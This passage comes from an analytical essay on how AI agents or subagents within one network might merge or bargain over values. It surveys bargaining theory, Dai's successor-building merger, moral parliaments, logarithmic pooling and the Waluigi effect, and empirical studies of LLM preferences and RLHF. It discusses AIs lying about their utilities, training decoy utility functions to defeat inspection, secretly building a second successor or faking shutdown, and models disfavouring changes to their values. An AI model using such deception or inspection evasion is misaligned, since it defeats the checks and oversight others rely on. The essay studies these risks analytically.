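The honesty agent's first lie gets it full disclosure, which is worth 2 to it instead of 1. It cares only about what the supplier hears, so it doesn't object to deceiving its partner. Once both agents exaggerate as far as they can, the sum no longer reflects how much either cares.

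Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, found the same incentive where several groups share one language model. The developer trains the model to maximise the groups' reported rewards, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for straying from the original model. A group that values every answer at least a little, but some more than others, can gain by understating the value of the answer it likes least, whatever the other groups report. It can also overstate its membership.

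*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much damage one liar can do when a model is trained, as is common, on people's judgments about which outputs are better. In the paper's worst case for one existing method, one person exaggerates a preference about a feature that affects nobody's utility, and the resulting model is almost worthless to the group.

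They also proved that if nobody can ever gain by lying to a training method, then with k people there are cases where it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total. The proof uses a theorem about voting by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which implies that a rule nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Following one voter gives a poor total when everyone else wants the opposite, and the two fixed options may both be bad.

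Some choices have a structure that makes it easier to get honest reports. Suppose three parties want 2, 5 and 9 servers, and each prefers a number closer to its own. If they take the average, the third party can raise the result from 5.3 to 9 by asking for 20. If they take the median, the result stays at 5 however much more it asks for. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply a median to people's estimated preferences and show that in suitable settings nobody gains much by lying. But a median ignores how strongly the outvoted party feels.

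Payments can also make honesty the best strategy. Sun and colleagues adapt a rule that charges each party for the loss it causes the others. Suppose the utilities in the server example are amounts of money. With honest reports, the omission wins by 4 to 3. Without the resource agent, the honesty agent would have gotten full disclosure and received 2 instead of 1, so the resource agent pays 1 and keeps 2 of its 3. If the honesty agent inflates the value of disclosure from 2 to 4, disclosure wins by 5 to 4. But this costs the resource agent 2, so the honesty agent pays 2 and is left with 0, instead of the 1 it would have had by reporting honestly.

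The payments have to go to an outsider, because a partner who received them would have a reason to increase them. Two AIs with no outsider to pay would have to destroy the money, and the values inside one model have no money.

Under Nash's bargaining solution, parties can gain by lying about the curvature of their utilities. An agent with square-root utility gets a third of the total when its partner's utility is linear, but it would get half if it became linear or pretended to be. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies bargaining in which both sides can lie about their utilities. One possible result is roughly the division they would reach by trading honestly in a market with equal starting budgets.

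Lies may therefore do little harm to a single division of goods. They are more dangerous in a merger, because the merged agent keeps maximising the false utility function. If it treats both agents as having linear utility, it will accept a gamble with a 55% chance of doubling all the cake and a 45% chance of losing it, which an agent with square-root utility would refuse.

### Why the loser would break the deal

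Two agents with linear utility may agree to a merger that gives all the cake to whichever is easier to satisfy. Ngo points out that once one agent learns it will get nothing, it has a strong incentive to leave. An agent that has just lost a coin toss has the same incentive.

A participant in a forum discussion gave an example of two countries, A and B. A would conquer B in a war with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die, with B surrendering unless it comes up 10. But if nothing enforces the result, A will go to war anyway after a 10. B's chance of being conquered then rises from 0.9 to 0.99, so B is better off refusing to roll.

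An AI that no longer exists can't go back on its word. This is an advantage of Dai's proposal that the parties build a new agent, check it during construction and give it everything they own. In later forum posts and comments, the process has four steps:

1. The AIs agree on a design for the new agent, including the weights.
2. They build it at a site that both of them monitor.
3. They transfer their assets gradually, so that neither gains much by stopping partway.
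4. Both of the original AIs shut down.

Dai also described a game that shows why neither AI would hold back. Two players face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Before they play, each submits a program to a construction service and can let the resulting machine move in the player's place. Both submit the same program, which cooperates if both players have handed over their moves and defects otherwise. A player who holds back therefore does worse than under mutual cooperation, because the other player's machine defects. The game assumes that the service follows its instructions exactly and that the machine can detect who has handed over control.

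The forum discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code?* covers whether rival AIs could do this in practice. One participant thinks building a successor on neutral ground is much easier than inspecting a rival, because neither side controls the site or has to reveal much about itself. A sceptic answers that either AI might secretly build a second successor or only pretend to shut down.

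Audits don't fully solve this problem, because an inspector can use logs to confirm that an AI is running certain code, but not that it is running nothing else. One suggestion is to fill the AI's spare computing power with puzzles whose answers are easy to check. If its hardware can do 100 units of work a second and the agreed program needs 60, the puzzles should use the other 40. This fails if the AI has hardware that the inspector doesn't know about, or can solve the puzzles faster than the inspector thinks possible.

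Another participant compared inspection to airport security. A clever traveller could try to hide contraband, but it is easier not to bring any, so the inspectors don't have to be smarter than the travellers. The sceptic replied that travellers know roughly how they will be searched and that they will go to jail if caught, whereas an AI has no idea what a rival will do and could be destroyed if it makes a mistake.

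### Networks with no utility function to inspect

Inspection is harder still if the parties have no explicit utility function. One critic of Dai's forecast argued that a neural network may encode its values in its parameters in a form that is hard to write down. Another compared AIs reading each other's code to humans coordinating by looking at each other's MRI scans.

Dai replied that the AIs wouldn't need to write their values down. They might isolate the parts of the two networks that encode their utility functions, then build an agent that maximises a weighted average of the outputs. He added that they would probably still have to look inside those parts to settle the weights.

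Even if the AIs could isolate these parts, averaging the outputs might not be simple. The network with larger outputs would dominate the average unless the AIs first agreed on a scale. Each part may also work only with its own network's internal representation of outcomes, so the merged agent would need a way to translate between the two representations. An AI preparing for a merger could also train a decoy that looked like its real utility function but gave different answers in rare cases.

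If a network's values are mixed up with everything else it does, there may be no separate values to isolate. Dai expected competition to favor AIs with separable values, since they could merge and so coordinate better. His argument assumes that separable values don't make an AI much less capable. If he is right, the winning AIs may not have values people like, because simple goals such as making paperclips are probably the easiest to separate and check.

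AIs without utility functions could also negotiate over how to train a joint successor. They would have to judge it largely by its behavior, and good behavior in tests is weaker evidence than a proof about its goals.

The parties inside a single model continue to exist after a merger. A shard that gets nothing under the merged function could still affect the model's behavior whenever something activates it, even if there was no decision to break the deal.

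### Dividing instead of merging

Some procedures don't require anyone to report a utility function. In cut-and-choose, one agent divides the resources into two piles and the other takes whichever it prefers. Suppose a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI have 10 tonnes of iron and 10 tonnes of brass. The thumbtack AI values a tonne of either metal at 1, and the paperclip AI values a tonne of iron at 1 and a tonne of brass at 0.2.

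If the paperclip AI divides, it can put almost all the iron in one pile and the brass with the remaining iron in the other. The thumbtack AI takes the second pile, which leaves the paperclip AI with about 83% of the total value by its own values. If the thumbtack AI divides, it can offer a pile of just over 6 tonnes of iron and keep the rest, which is worth about 70% of the total by its own values.

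Either agent can guarantee itself at least half by its own standards, however weak it is, so a much stronger agent would probably refuse to use the procedure. The chooser also has a reason to hide its preferences beforehand, since a divider who knows them can leave it with barely more than half. The agents can't use piles to settle a shared question, such as whether to tell the supplier an awkward fact.

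Stronger parties may accept separate areas of control, with shares that reflect their strength. Kaczmarek and colleagues apply this approach to a donor's moral uncertainty by giving each moral theory a budget. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* also gives each theory its own share and allows trades between them. A minority with a tenth of the resources keeps that tenth even if the majority's goal later takes far fewer resources to achieve.

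The parties can still waste resources by working separately, so they need to trade. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* shows how a division that looks fair can leave gains unclaimed. Suppose Alice and Bob have 50 tokens each, and a token is worth $1 to Alice and $3 to Bob. If Bob buys all of Alice's tokens for $100, each of them gains $50. But the trade brings back the incentive to lie, because Alice can ask for more by pretending that each token is worth $2.90 to her.

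Giving each agent its own area also does little to protect values that concern everyone's behavior. An agent that values honesty and controls one department can keep that department honest, but it has to offer the others something in return for honesty in theirs. The agents also have to guard the borders between their areas for as long as the arrangement lasts, which Dai hoped a merger would make unnecessary.

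### The moral parliament

Voting is one way to make shared decisions. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea that Bostrom suggested in 2006. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how plausible the person finds it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and a lottery picks an option, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes.

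Without the bargaining, this is a random ballot, and nobody gains by voting dishonestly. A delegate's vote matters only if the lottery picks it, so its best vote is for its favorite option. With k equal parties whose utilities can't fall below zero, the ballot also achieves, on average, at least 1/k of the best possible total utility, because each party has a 1/k chance of getting its best outcome. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that no method that rules out profitable lies can do better in the worst case.

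Bargaining can improve on a random ballot. Suppose two parties each value their own favorite at 1, the other's favorite at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. If they have 60% and 40% of the votes, a random ballot between their favorites gives them expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If they agree to vote for the compromise instead, each gets 0.7.

A majority with 80% of the votes won't give up its favorite entirely, but the minority can offer to move its 20% of the votes to the compromise if the majority moves 20% there too. The majority's favorite then has a 60% chance and the compromise 40%. This gives the majority 0.88 instead of 0.80, and the minority 0.28 instead of 0.20.

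In an example from Newberry and Ord, Kira has to choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 consider only human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 care about pigs but not clams, so they want the linguine. Ten care about all animals and want the curry, and the last 20 object only to pork. Only 30 delegates think the curry is permissible, but nobody strongly objects to it, so Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose it.

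A lottery can also select an option that almost nobody wants. To prevent this, Newberry and Ord suggest letting the delegates believe there will be a lottery, then choosing whichever option gets the most votes. This works when everyone has moved to the same compromise, but not in the 80-20 case, where the majority's favorite would win by 60 to 40 and the minority would get nothing in return for its deal.

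In a thought experiment, we can assume that the delegates don't know about the trick, but separate AIs would discover it if they could inspect the procedure. They would then stop making concessions based on a lottery that never happens. Newberry and Ord note that we could also assume that the delegates have no incentive to misrepresent their preferences, but this doesn't help a designer whose parties can lie.

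Majority voting can also produce cycles. If three equal groups of delegates rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A parliament that takes one decision at a time may make a series of choices that every party likes less than another series it could have made. Voting on all future decisions at once would avoid this, but the choice would be hopelessly complex.

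### Auctions and prediction markets

In an auction, parties can save their influence for the decisions they care about most. Suppose a majority gets 80 credits and a minority gets 20 to spend on ten decisions. The majority cares equally about all of them and bids 8 on each. The minority cares about only one and bids 20, so it wins that decision. If the winner pays the loser's bid, the minority pays 8 and has 12 credits left.

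The initial credits work much like bargaining weights, so the parties still have to negotiate over them. A party can also bid on decisions it doesn't care about to make a rival spend more. With several parties, the highest bidder may win even though the losers together care more about the decision. Subagents inside a model could hold an auction only if training or a designer gave them a currency.

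Prediction markets deal with disagreements about facts. Suppose one subagent puts the probability that a supplier will fall for a bluff at 0.8, and another puts it at 0.3. They can trade a contract that pays one credit if the bluff works, at a price between 0.3 and 0.8 credits. The price gives the model a single forecast, and the better forecaster gains credits that it can use to influence later decisions.

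The market can't determine whether a successful bluff is good. A minority gains influence if its forecasts are accurate and loses it if they are poor, even if its values are good, as happens under Critch's changing weights. A subagent may also bet against its own beliefs. If the model bluffs only when the price is above 0.5, a subagent that wants the servers might spend a few credits to push the price up.

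### Garrabrant's weighted product

The merged agent could also go on bargaining on the parties' behalf, by making Nash's formula its goal. Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, uses that name for a group of techniques that tend to maximise a geometric average, including Nash bargaining. With two parties, the merged agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[u₁]^p₁ × E[u₂]^p₂.

E[uᵢ] is party i's expected utility, measured from a zero point such as the disagreement point. The exponents are the same as in Nash's formula.

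If two parties value money linearly and start from zero, an agent that maximises the product of their utilities, with exponents of 0.9 and 0.1, divides $100 into $90 and $10. Maximising a sum with those weights would give the minority nothing. Under the product, every party with a positive exponent gets something, provided some policy leaves all of them above zero. Small changes in the exponents also change the division only slightly, while a small change in the weights of a sum can move the whole amount from one party to the other.

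The agent calculates each party's expected utility before multiplying them together. It therefore accepts the gamble that an agent maximizing the logarithmic merged function would refuse. The gamble has even odds of halving the resources or increasing them by 90%. Both parties expect to gain 20%, so the product rises too.

The result is also fair on one particular scale. In the server negotiation, Nash's solution with equal power gives the resource agent 2.5 and the honesty agent 1.25. If we divide each agent's utility by the amount it gets here, both agents get 1. No available lottery gives a total above 2, and any other lottery leaves at least one agent below 1. On this scale, the same deal maximises both the total and the utility of the worse-off agent.

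This alternative gives up the independence axiom. In Garrabrant's example, a married couple is deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, and moving there would be excellent for him and no worse than Boston for her. The example doesn't specify utilities, but we can give Alice 3, 2 and 2 for Atlanta, Boston and California, and Bob 1, 3 and 8.

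| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Boston | 2.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 6.6 | 14.5 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2.0 | 7.0 | 14.0 |

If California is impossible from the start, the couple chooses Boston. If it is possible, they choose Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob already expects to do well. Adding the same chance of California to both options reverses the couple's preference, which the axiom forbids.

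Suppose the job offer then falls through. An agent that considered only the remaining options would switch to Boston, but Garrabrant's couple moves to Atlanta as planned. Bob accepts a worse result now because he would have done better had the offer come. If Alice and Bob were separate AIs, Bob would now have a reason to break the deal, so the weighted product still needs enforcement. It also doesn't remove the incentive to lie about curvature, and threats can still change the zero point.

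One critic found it strange that an agent's preference between two cities should depend on the chance it once gave to a third. The critic argued that geometric averages appeal to us because people's utility is roughly logarithmic in most resources, which an ordinary utility function can represent. That might explain why we like dividing a cake equally, but it doesn't help two AIs whose utilities are linear and who want the merged agent to keep giving something to both.

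### Bargaining over procedures

Ngo argues that agents should bargain over how they will make decisions instead of settling the outcomes in advance. He mainly objects to a weighted sum because nothing protects the parties' separate interests once they have merged. They can't foresee every choice the merged agent will face, so they can't know what they are giving up.

Outsiders can exploit an agent that maximises a weighted sum. Suppose a merged agent gives equal weight to Alice and Bob, whose utilities are linear, and one of Alice's allies offers the agent slightly cheaper pies on condition that Alice eats them. The agent may then spend Bob's resources on pies for Alice. If the parties had agreed that Bob would control half the budget, the offer would affect only Alice's half. Ngo grants that we could treat such problems as the practical difficulties any idealised theory faces, but he thinks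 they suggest that expected utility maximisation is missing something more basic.

One reply is that fully informed parties would still choose a weighted sum. If they knew each other's utilities and all the options, they could work out where any procedure would lead, and they would replace any result that both could improve on. The plan they settled on would therefore maximise some weighted sum, by the geometry of the Pareto frontier.

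That is a good argument about ideal parties, but it leaves open how real ones would get the information they need. Ngo's proposal is most useful when the parties can't trust each other's reports or foresee their choices. Even then, procedures have their own drawbacks, such as the limits on methods that rule out lying.

Jeremy Gillen objected that internal conflict makes an agent's goals hard to keep stable. Parts that keep separate interests also have a reason to seek more influence. In an auction, for example, one subagent might accumulate credits until the whole agent behaved quite differently. Fixed areas of control would limit this, but they would also stop the agent from moving resources to where they do the most good. A single utility function avoids the contest for influence, if the parties can install it securely and remove what remains of their old goals.

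Vladimir Nesov questioned the inference from how agents cooperate to how a mind is composed, since an agent can choose to heed others without being made of them. For example, the purchasing model could let an outside auditor veto its messages to suppliers even if it had a single utility function and no honesty subagent. Groups' need for good procedures is therefore weak evidence that a capable mind must contain a group. But the auditor has influence only while the model chooses to respect the veto, whereas a party with its own vote or budget has some means of resisting if the others change their minds.

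## Modelling one neural network as a pool of subagents

If a mind contains several subagents, some rule must combine their separate goals into a single course of behavior. Lee and colleagues (ICML 2026) propose such a rule for neural networks. Each of their subagents is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the next word a model writes, and its utility for an outcome is the log of the probability it assigns to that outcome. It acts by sampling an outcome from its distribution.

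The logarithm comes from training, where language models learn to maximise the log-probability of their training text. Lee and colleagues therefore assume that a network implicitly values log-probability. This assumption can look odd, because a model that predicts plots well may assign high probability to a murder in the last chapter of a crime novel, and that would count as a preference for the murder.

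### From added utilities to a pool

Suppose the subagents have weights β₁ to βₙ that add up to 1. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the network's utility for an outcome o is a weighted sum:

U(o) = β₁ log P₁(o) + … + βₙ log Pₙ(o).

To turn these utilities back into probabilities, Lee and colleagues use softmax, the function at the end of most language models. It raises e to the power of each utility and divides the results by their total. Raising e to a sum of logarithms gives a product, so the network's distribution is

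P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a logarithmic pool. The last layer of a language model also gives each word a score and applies softmax, so if the scores are sums of contributions from several components, the output is a logarithmic pool of those components. The formula therefore suits real networks, though this doesn't show that the components want anything.

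Unlike the merged agents in earlier sections, the pool isn't an expected utility maximiser, because it sometimes produces outcomes other than the one with the highest weighted sum. Its subagents' utilities also can't be rescaled freely. Doubling the resource agent's utilities in the server negotiation left its preferences unchanged, but doubling a subagent's log-probabilities turns it into a different subagent that picks its favorite outcome more often.

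The main alternative is a linear pool, which takes a weighted average of the subagents' probabilities: P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o). A network could produce it by choosing one subagent at random, with probabilities given by the weights, and letting that subagent act alone. Unlike a logarithmic pool, a linear pool doesn't let a subagent with positive weight veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero.

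### When a subagent gains from joining

A subagent gains from joining if its expected utility is higher when outcomes come from the pool than when they come from its own distribution:

E_P[log Pᵢ] > E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ].

Suppose the purchasing model contains an honesty subagent and a resource subagent with equal weights. The model can volunteer information to the supplier, bluff, or send a plain reply. The table lists the probabilities of these outcomes in that order, for a pair of subagents that mostly agree and a pair that don't.

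| | Mostly agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty subagent | 0.08, 0.02, 0.90 | 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 |
| Resource subagent | 0.02, 0.08, 0.90 | 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.041, 0.041, 0.918 | 0.243, 0.243, 0.515 |
| Change in expected utility for each | +0.016 | −0.21 |

With equal weights, we multiply the two probabilities for each outcome and take the square root. For the pair that mostly agree, this gives 0.04, 0.04 and 0.90. These add up to 0.98, so we divide each by 0.98 to get the pool's probabilities. The honesty subagent's expected utility by itself is 0.08 ln 0.08 + 0.02 ln 0.02 + 0.90 ln 0.90, or about −0.375. Under the pool's probabilities, it rises to about −0.360.

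The honesty subagent gains even though the model now bluffs twice as often. The model volunteers information less often, and about half of the lost probability goes to plain replies, which this subagent values far more than volunteering. The rest goes to bluffs, which it values only somewhat less than volunteering. When the subagents disagree, the honesty subagent values volunteering and plain replies equally, so it gains nothing from a shift to plain replies that could offset the extra bluffs.

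These gains depend on what we assume a subagent would do alone. The honesty subagent likes plain replies best, but alone it sends them only 90% of the time, because in the theory it draws outcomes at random. If it could choose its favorite outcome every time, its expected utility would be −0.105, and no pool with the resource subagent could match that. In these examples, a subagent gains because the pool raises the probability of an outcome that both already favor. This benefit is narrower than the gains from trade that lead separate agents to merge.

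### What the theorems establish

With only two possible outcomes, two subagents with different distributions can't both benefit. Suppose the outcomes are a plain reply and a bluff, and one subagent gives the plain reply a probability of 0.6 while the other gives it 0.9. With equal weights, the pool gives it about 0.79. The first subagent gains about 0.08, because it favors plain replies and the pool makes them more likely. The other loses 0.25. If the subagents favor opposite outcomes, both lose.

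A linear pool can't benefit every subagent either, however many outcomes there are. Averaging different distributions spreads probability more widely, and Lee and colleagues prove that the weighted average of the subagents' gains is negative whenever their distributions differ. In the example where the subagents mostly agree, the linear pool gives the outcomes probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90, and each subagent loses about 0.04.

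With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can make every subagent strictly better off. In the example that proves this, all the subagents strongly favor one shared outcome, and each gives a small probability to a private outcome that the others consider very unlikely. Pooling reduces the probability of the private outcomes to almost zero. This works for any weights, as long as no subagent has all the weight.

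But for some sets of subagents, no weights let every subagent gain. Suppose three subagents each give a different outcome a probability of 0.98 and the other two outcomes 0.01 each. Each subagent gains only if the pool makes its favorite outcome more than 98% likely, which is impossible for all three at once. In the earlier sections, bargaining could always find some deal if the parties' fallback was bad enough. Here the fallback is each subagent controlling the network alone, which is hard for a pool to improve on.

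The theory also allows a subagent to be a pool of smaller parts, and such a parent can gain while one of its parts loses. We can split the honesty subagent from the first example into two equally weighted parts:

| | Volunteers, bluffs, plain reply | Change from joining the network |
|---|---|---|
| Strict part | 0.081, 0.002, 0.917 | −0.14 |
| Lenient part | 0.068, 0.169, 0.763 | +0.26 |
| Honesty subagent as a whole | 0.08, 0.02, 0.90 | +0.016 |

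The strict part tolerates almost no bluffing, but the network bluffs 4% of the time. If these parts matter in their own right, the honesty subagent's consent to a merger doesn't show that the merger is good for all of its parts. Dividing an agent more finely can also turn a deal that benefits everyone into one that doesn't, even though the network's behavior stays the same.

We can't restore unanimity by splitting a network into near-copies of itself. Lee and colleagues prove that if the parts differ only slightly from the whole, they generally can't all gain. Exact copies would neither gain nor lose.

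### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model to be helpful, for example, can make it easier to elicit hostile behavior. They increase the weight on a benevolent subagent, "Luigi", but allow the network's overall distribution to change only slightly. If the permitted change is small enough and no subagent aligned with Luigi loses weight, an opposed subagent, "Waluigi" (named after Luigi's rival in Nintendo's games), must gain weight to offset Luigi's extra influence.

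They also prove that, for the same small overall change to the network, deliberately bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. Both results are approximations that hold for small changes. The first also depends heavily on keeping the network close to its original behavior, so it doesn't imply that all training in good behavior strengthens an opposite.

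Lee and colleagues call this analysis a theoretical baseline and say it doesn't identify a mechanism in any particular model. "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are names for components of the probability model, which need not correspond to circuits in a network or to recognisable personas.

Another of their theorems shows that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as a logarithmic pool of two, ten or a thousand different subagents. Two researchers could therefore explain the same outputs with different sets of subagents, and they couldn't tell from the outputs alone which set was right. Finding the real subagents, if there are any, would require evidence from inside the network or from how it changes in training.

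### Do language models have stable utilities?

It is easier to measure what a whole model prefers. Such measurements matter for mergers between AIs, because the parties can't add their utilities if those utilities change from one question to the next. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the preferences of 23 language models over 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly showed each model two outcomes and made it choose one, swapping the order to cancel any bias towards the first option.

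They then fitted a utility function that allows for some inconsistency. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the model chooses x over y with probability

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model chooses the better outcome about 84% of the time.

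Larger models' choices fitted this pattern better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles a quarter of the time. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. Simple classifiers could predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, which is some evidence that the networks represent these utilities.

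Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were less favorable to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, which bears directly on whether a model would accept a merger. They did not take this as evidence that current models actively resist such changes.

Later work confirmed that models give consistent answers but found less evidence that these answers guide their behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

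Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, because judges preferred what they wrote when urged to try hard 76.8% of the time. The models also responded to some consequences, since work tied to a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work tied to no cause. The experiment measures only writing quality, so these preferences might still affect which plan an agent chooses, but a model has little reason to bargain over a ranking that doesn't motivate it.

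### Preferences that depend on the task

Mazeika and colleagues had checked that their results held under translation, rewording and irrelevant text. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead. They gave five models choices among 50 outcomes, either with no task or while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' overall rankings changed little, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks.

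The rates at which models traded one outcome for another varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

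We would expect these shifts if different tasks activated different shards. But a model writing for Reddit may just be predicting what Reddit users would choose, and Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate the two explanations.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They wrote 100 "ladders", each made up of seven versions of an outcome with different amounts of one good or bad feature. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should prefer a better version of that outcome at least as strongly. On average across 16 model configurations, this held in only 59.5% of cases, where the chance of choosing the ladder's outcome over a fixed alternative never fell as the outcome improved. Yet when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

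This test is strict because the researchers asked each question 20 times, so one changed answer could make a whole ladder fail. Most of the curves rose overall. The results still count against the idea that coherence simply grows with size. Without step-by-step reasoning, the smallest, middle and largest GPT-5.4 models passed 25.3%, 54.1% and 41.3% of the time. With reasoning, they passed 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6% of the time.

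The values a model expresses also depend on how researchers ask. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the values that models express in short and long answers. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers about their preferences with their choices in the final round of games, where they have no later rounds to plan for. The answers predicted the choices imperfectly, and did so most consistently for preferences about how much money the model itself would get. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that no single utility function reproduces six models' judgments about flights, apartments and hotels, though the models were judging on behalf of a person. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*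 (2026) finds that pressuring models and reframing their dilemmas shifted some values, while others resisted change.

These experiments do not test Lee and colleagues' theorems, which hold whether or not any network contains subagents. They suggest that today's models have broad priorities stable enough to describe with a utility function, but lack the precise exchange rates that a weighted sum requires. In the server negotiation, a 2.47-fold shift from equal weights towards honesty would be enough to reverse the decision, so two AIs that measured their values during one task could build a successor that neither would endorse during another.

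## What happened when values were actually combined

The case for mergers is theoretical, and none of its proponents cites AIs that have negotiated one. In the closest real cases, people combine the values. Developers fit one reward function to many people's conflicting judgments, researchers average networks trained on different goals, and companies run groups of agents that serve different users. None of the parties can refuse the terms, so the results are better evidence about what happens to values after a merger than about whether AIs would agree to one.

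### One reward model for many people

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these choices, which gives every answer a score, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The usual method assumes that all the choices come from one utility function u, plus some noise, so that the probability of someone choosing answer a over answer b is

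e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

If people disagree, no single utility function u describes them all, and the reward model becomes a compromise that nobody negotiated. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with enough data, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the other options.

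Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users value other content at 1 and grant information at 0, while the remaining 20% value grant information at 10 and other content at 0. Grant information has the higher average utility, 2 versus 0.8, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it lower.

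More data wouldn't help. If the low-income students valued grant information at 2 instead of 10, its average utility would be only 0.4, but every student would still make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons like these. Borda count also gives everyone equal weight, but it sums each answer's position in people's rankings instead of its utility to them. Someone whose education depends on an answer therefore counts no more than someone who slightly prefers another.

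In practice, the match with Borda count is looser. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that developers see only a small sample of comparisons, and that the reward model has to generalize to new questions. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that other training objectives reproduce other voting rules, so developers could also choose a different rule.

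Two goals for the same model can also conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which half of the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Comparisons used in training | Scored the harmful answer higher | Identified the more helpful answer to harmless prompts |
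|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of its ability to recognise helpful answers but still preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time, because an answer that complies with a harmful request often looks very helpful. The researchers then trained a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer. When answers were compared by their average score, this model preferred the harmful one 32.1% of the time. Comparing them by the bottom of the range reduced this to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy about helpfulness. Using the bottom of the range works somewhat like a veto, since an answer must score tolerably on both goals.

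### How minorities lose

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of users who preferred different kinds of answers. They measured how a reward model's accuracy changed as one group increasingly outnumbered the other.

| Majority users per minority user | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
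| 6 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even when the majority outnumbered the minority by only two to one, the reward model predicted the minority's preferences no better than a coin toss. With larger majorities, it was wrong more often than right. The minority's influence fell much faster than its share of the users.

A minority can lose even when granting its wishes would barely affect the majority. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and cared little about length. The other 20% wanted short reviews and didn't mind whether they were positive. A short, positive review would have satisfied everyone, but the trained model wrote positive reviews that were too long for the minority. A fixed weighted sum of the two groups' utilities would have favored shorter reviews whenever they left the majority no worse off,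 so this loss came from the training method rather than a conflict of values.

Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy is to sort users into groups by their choices, fit a separate reward model to each group, and repeatedly train the language model to please whichever group it currently serves worst. They tested it on 50 prompts, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Averaged over three pairs of groups, the minority preferred the new answers to the original model's in 57% of cases, compared with 45% when there was a single reward model and a majority of ten to one. The majority did about equally well under both methods, at 57% and 55%. Small differences mean little with so few prompts.

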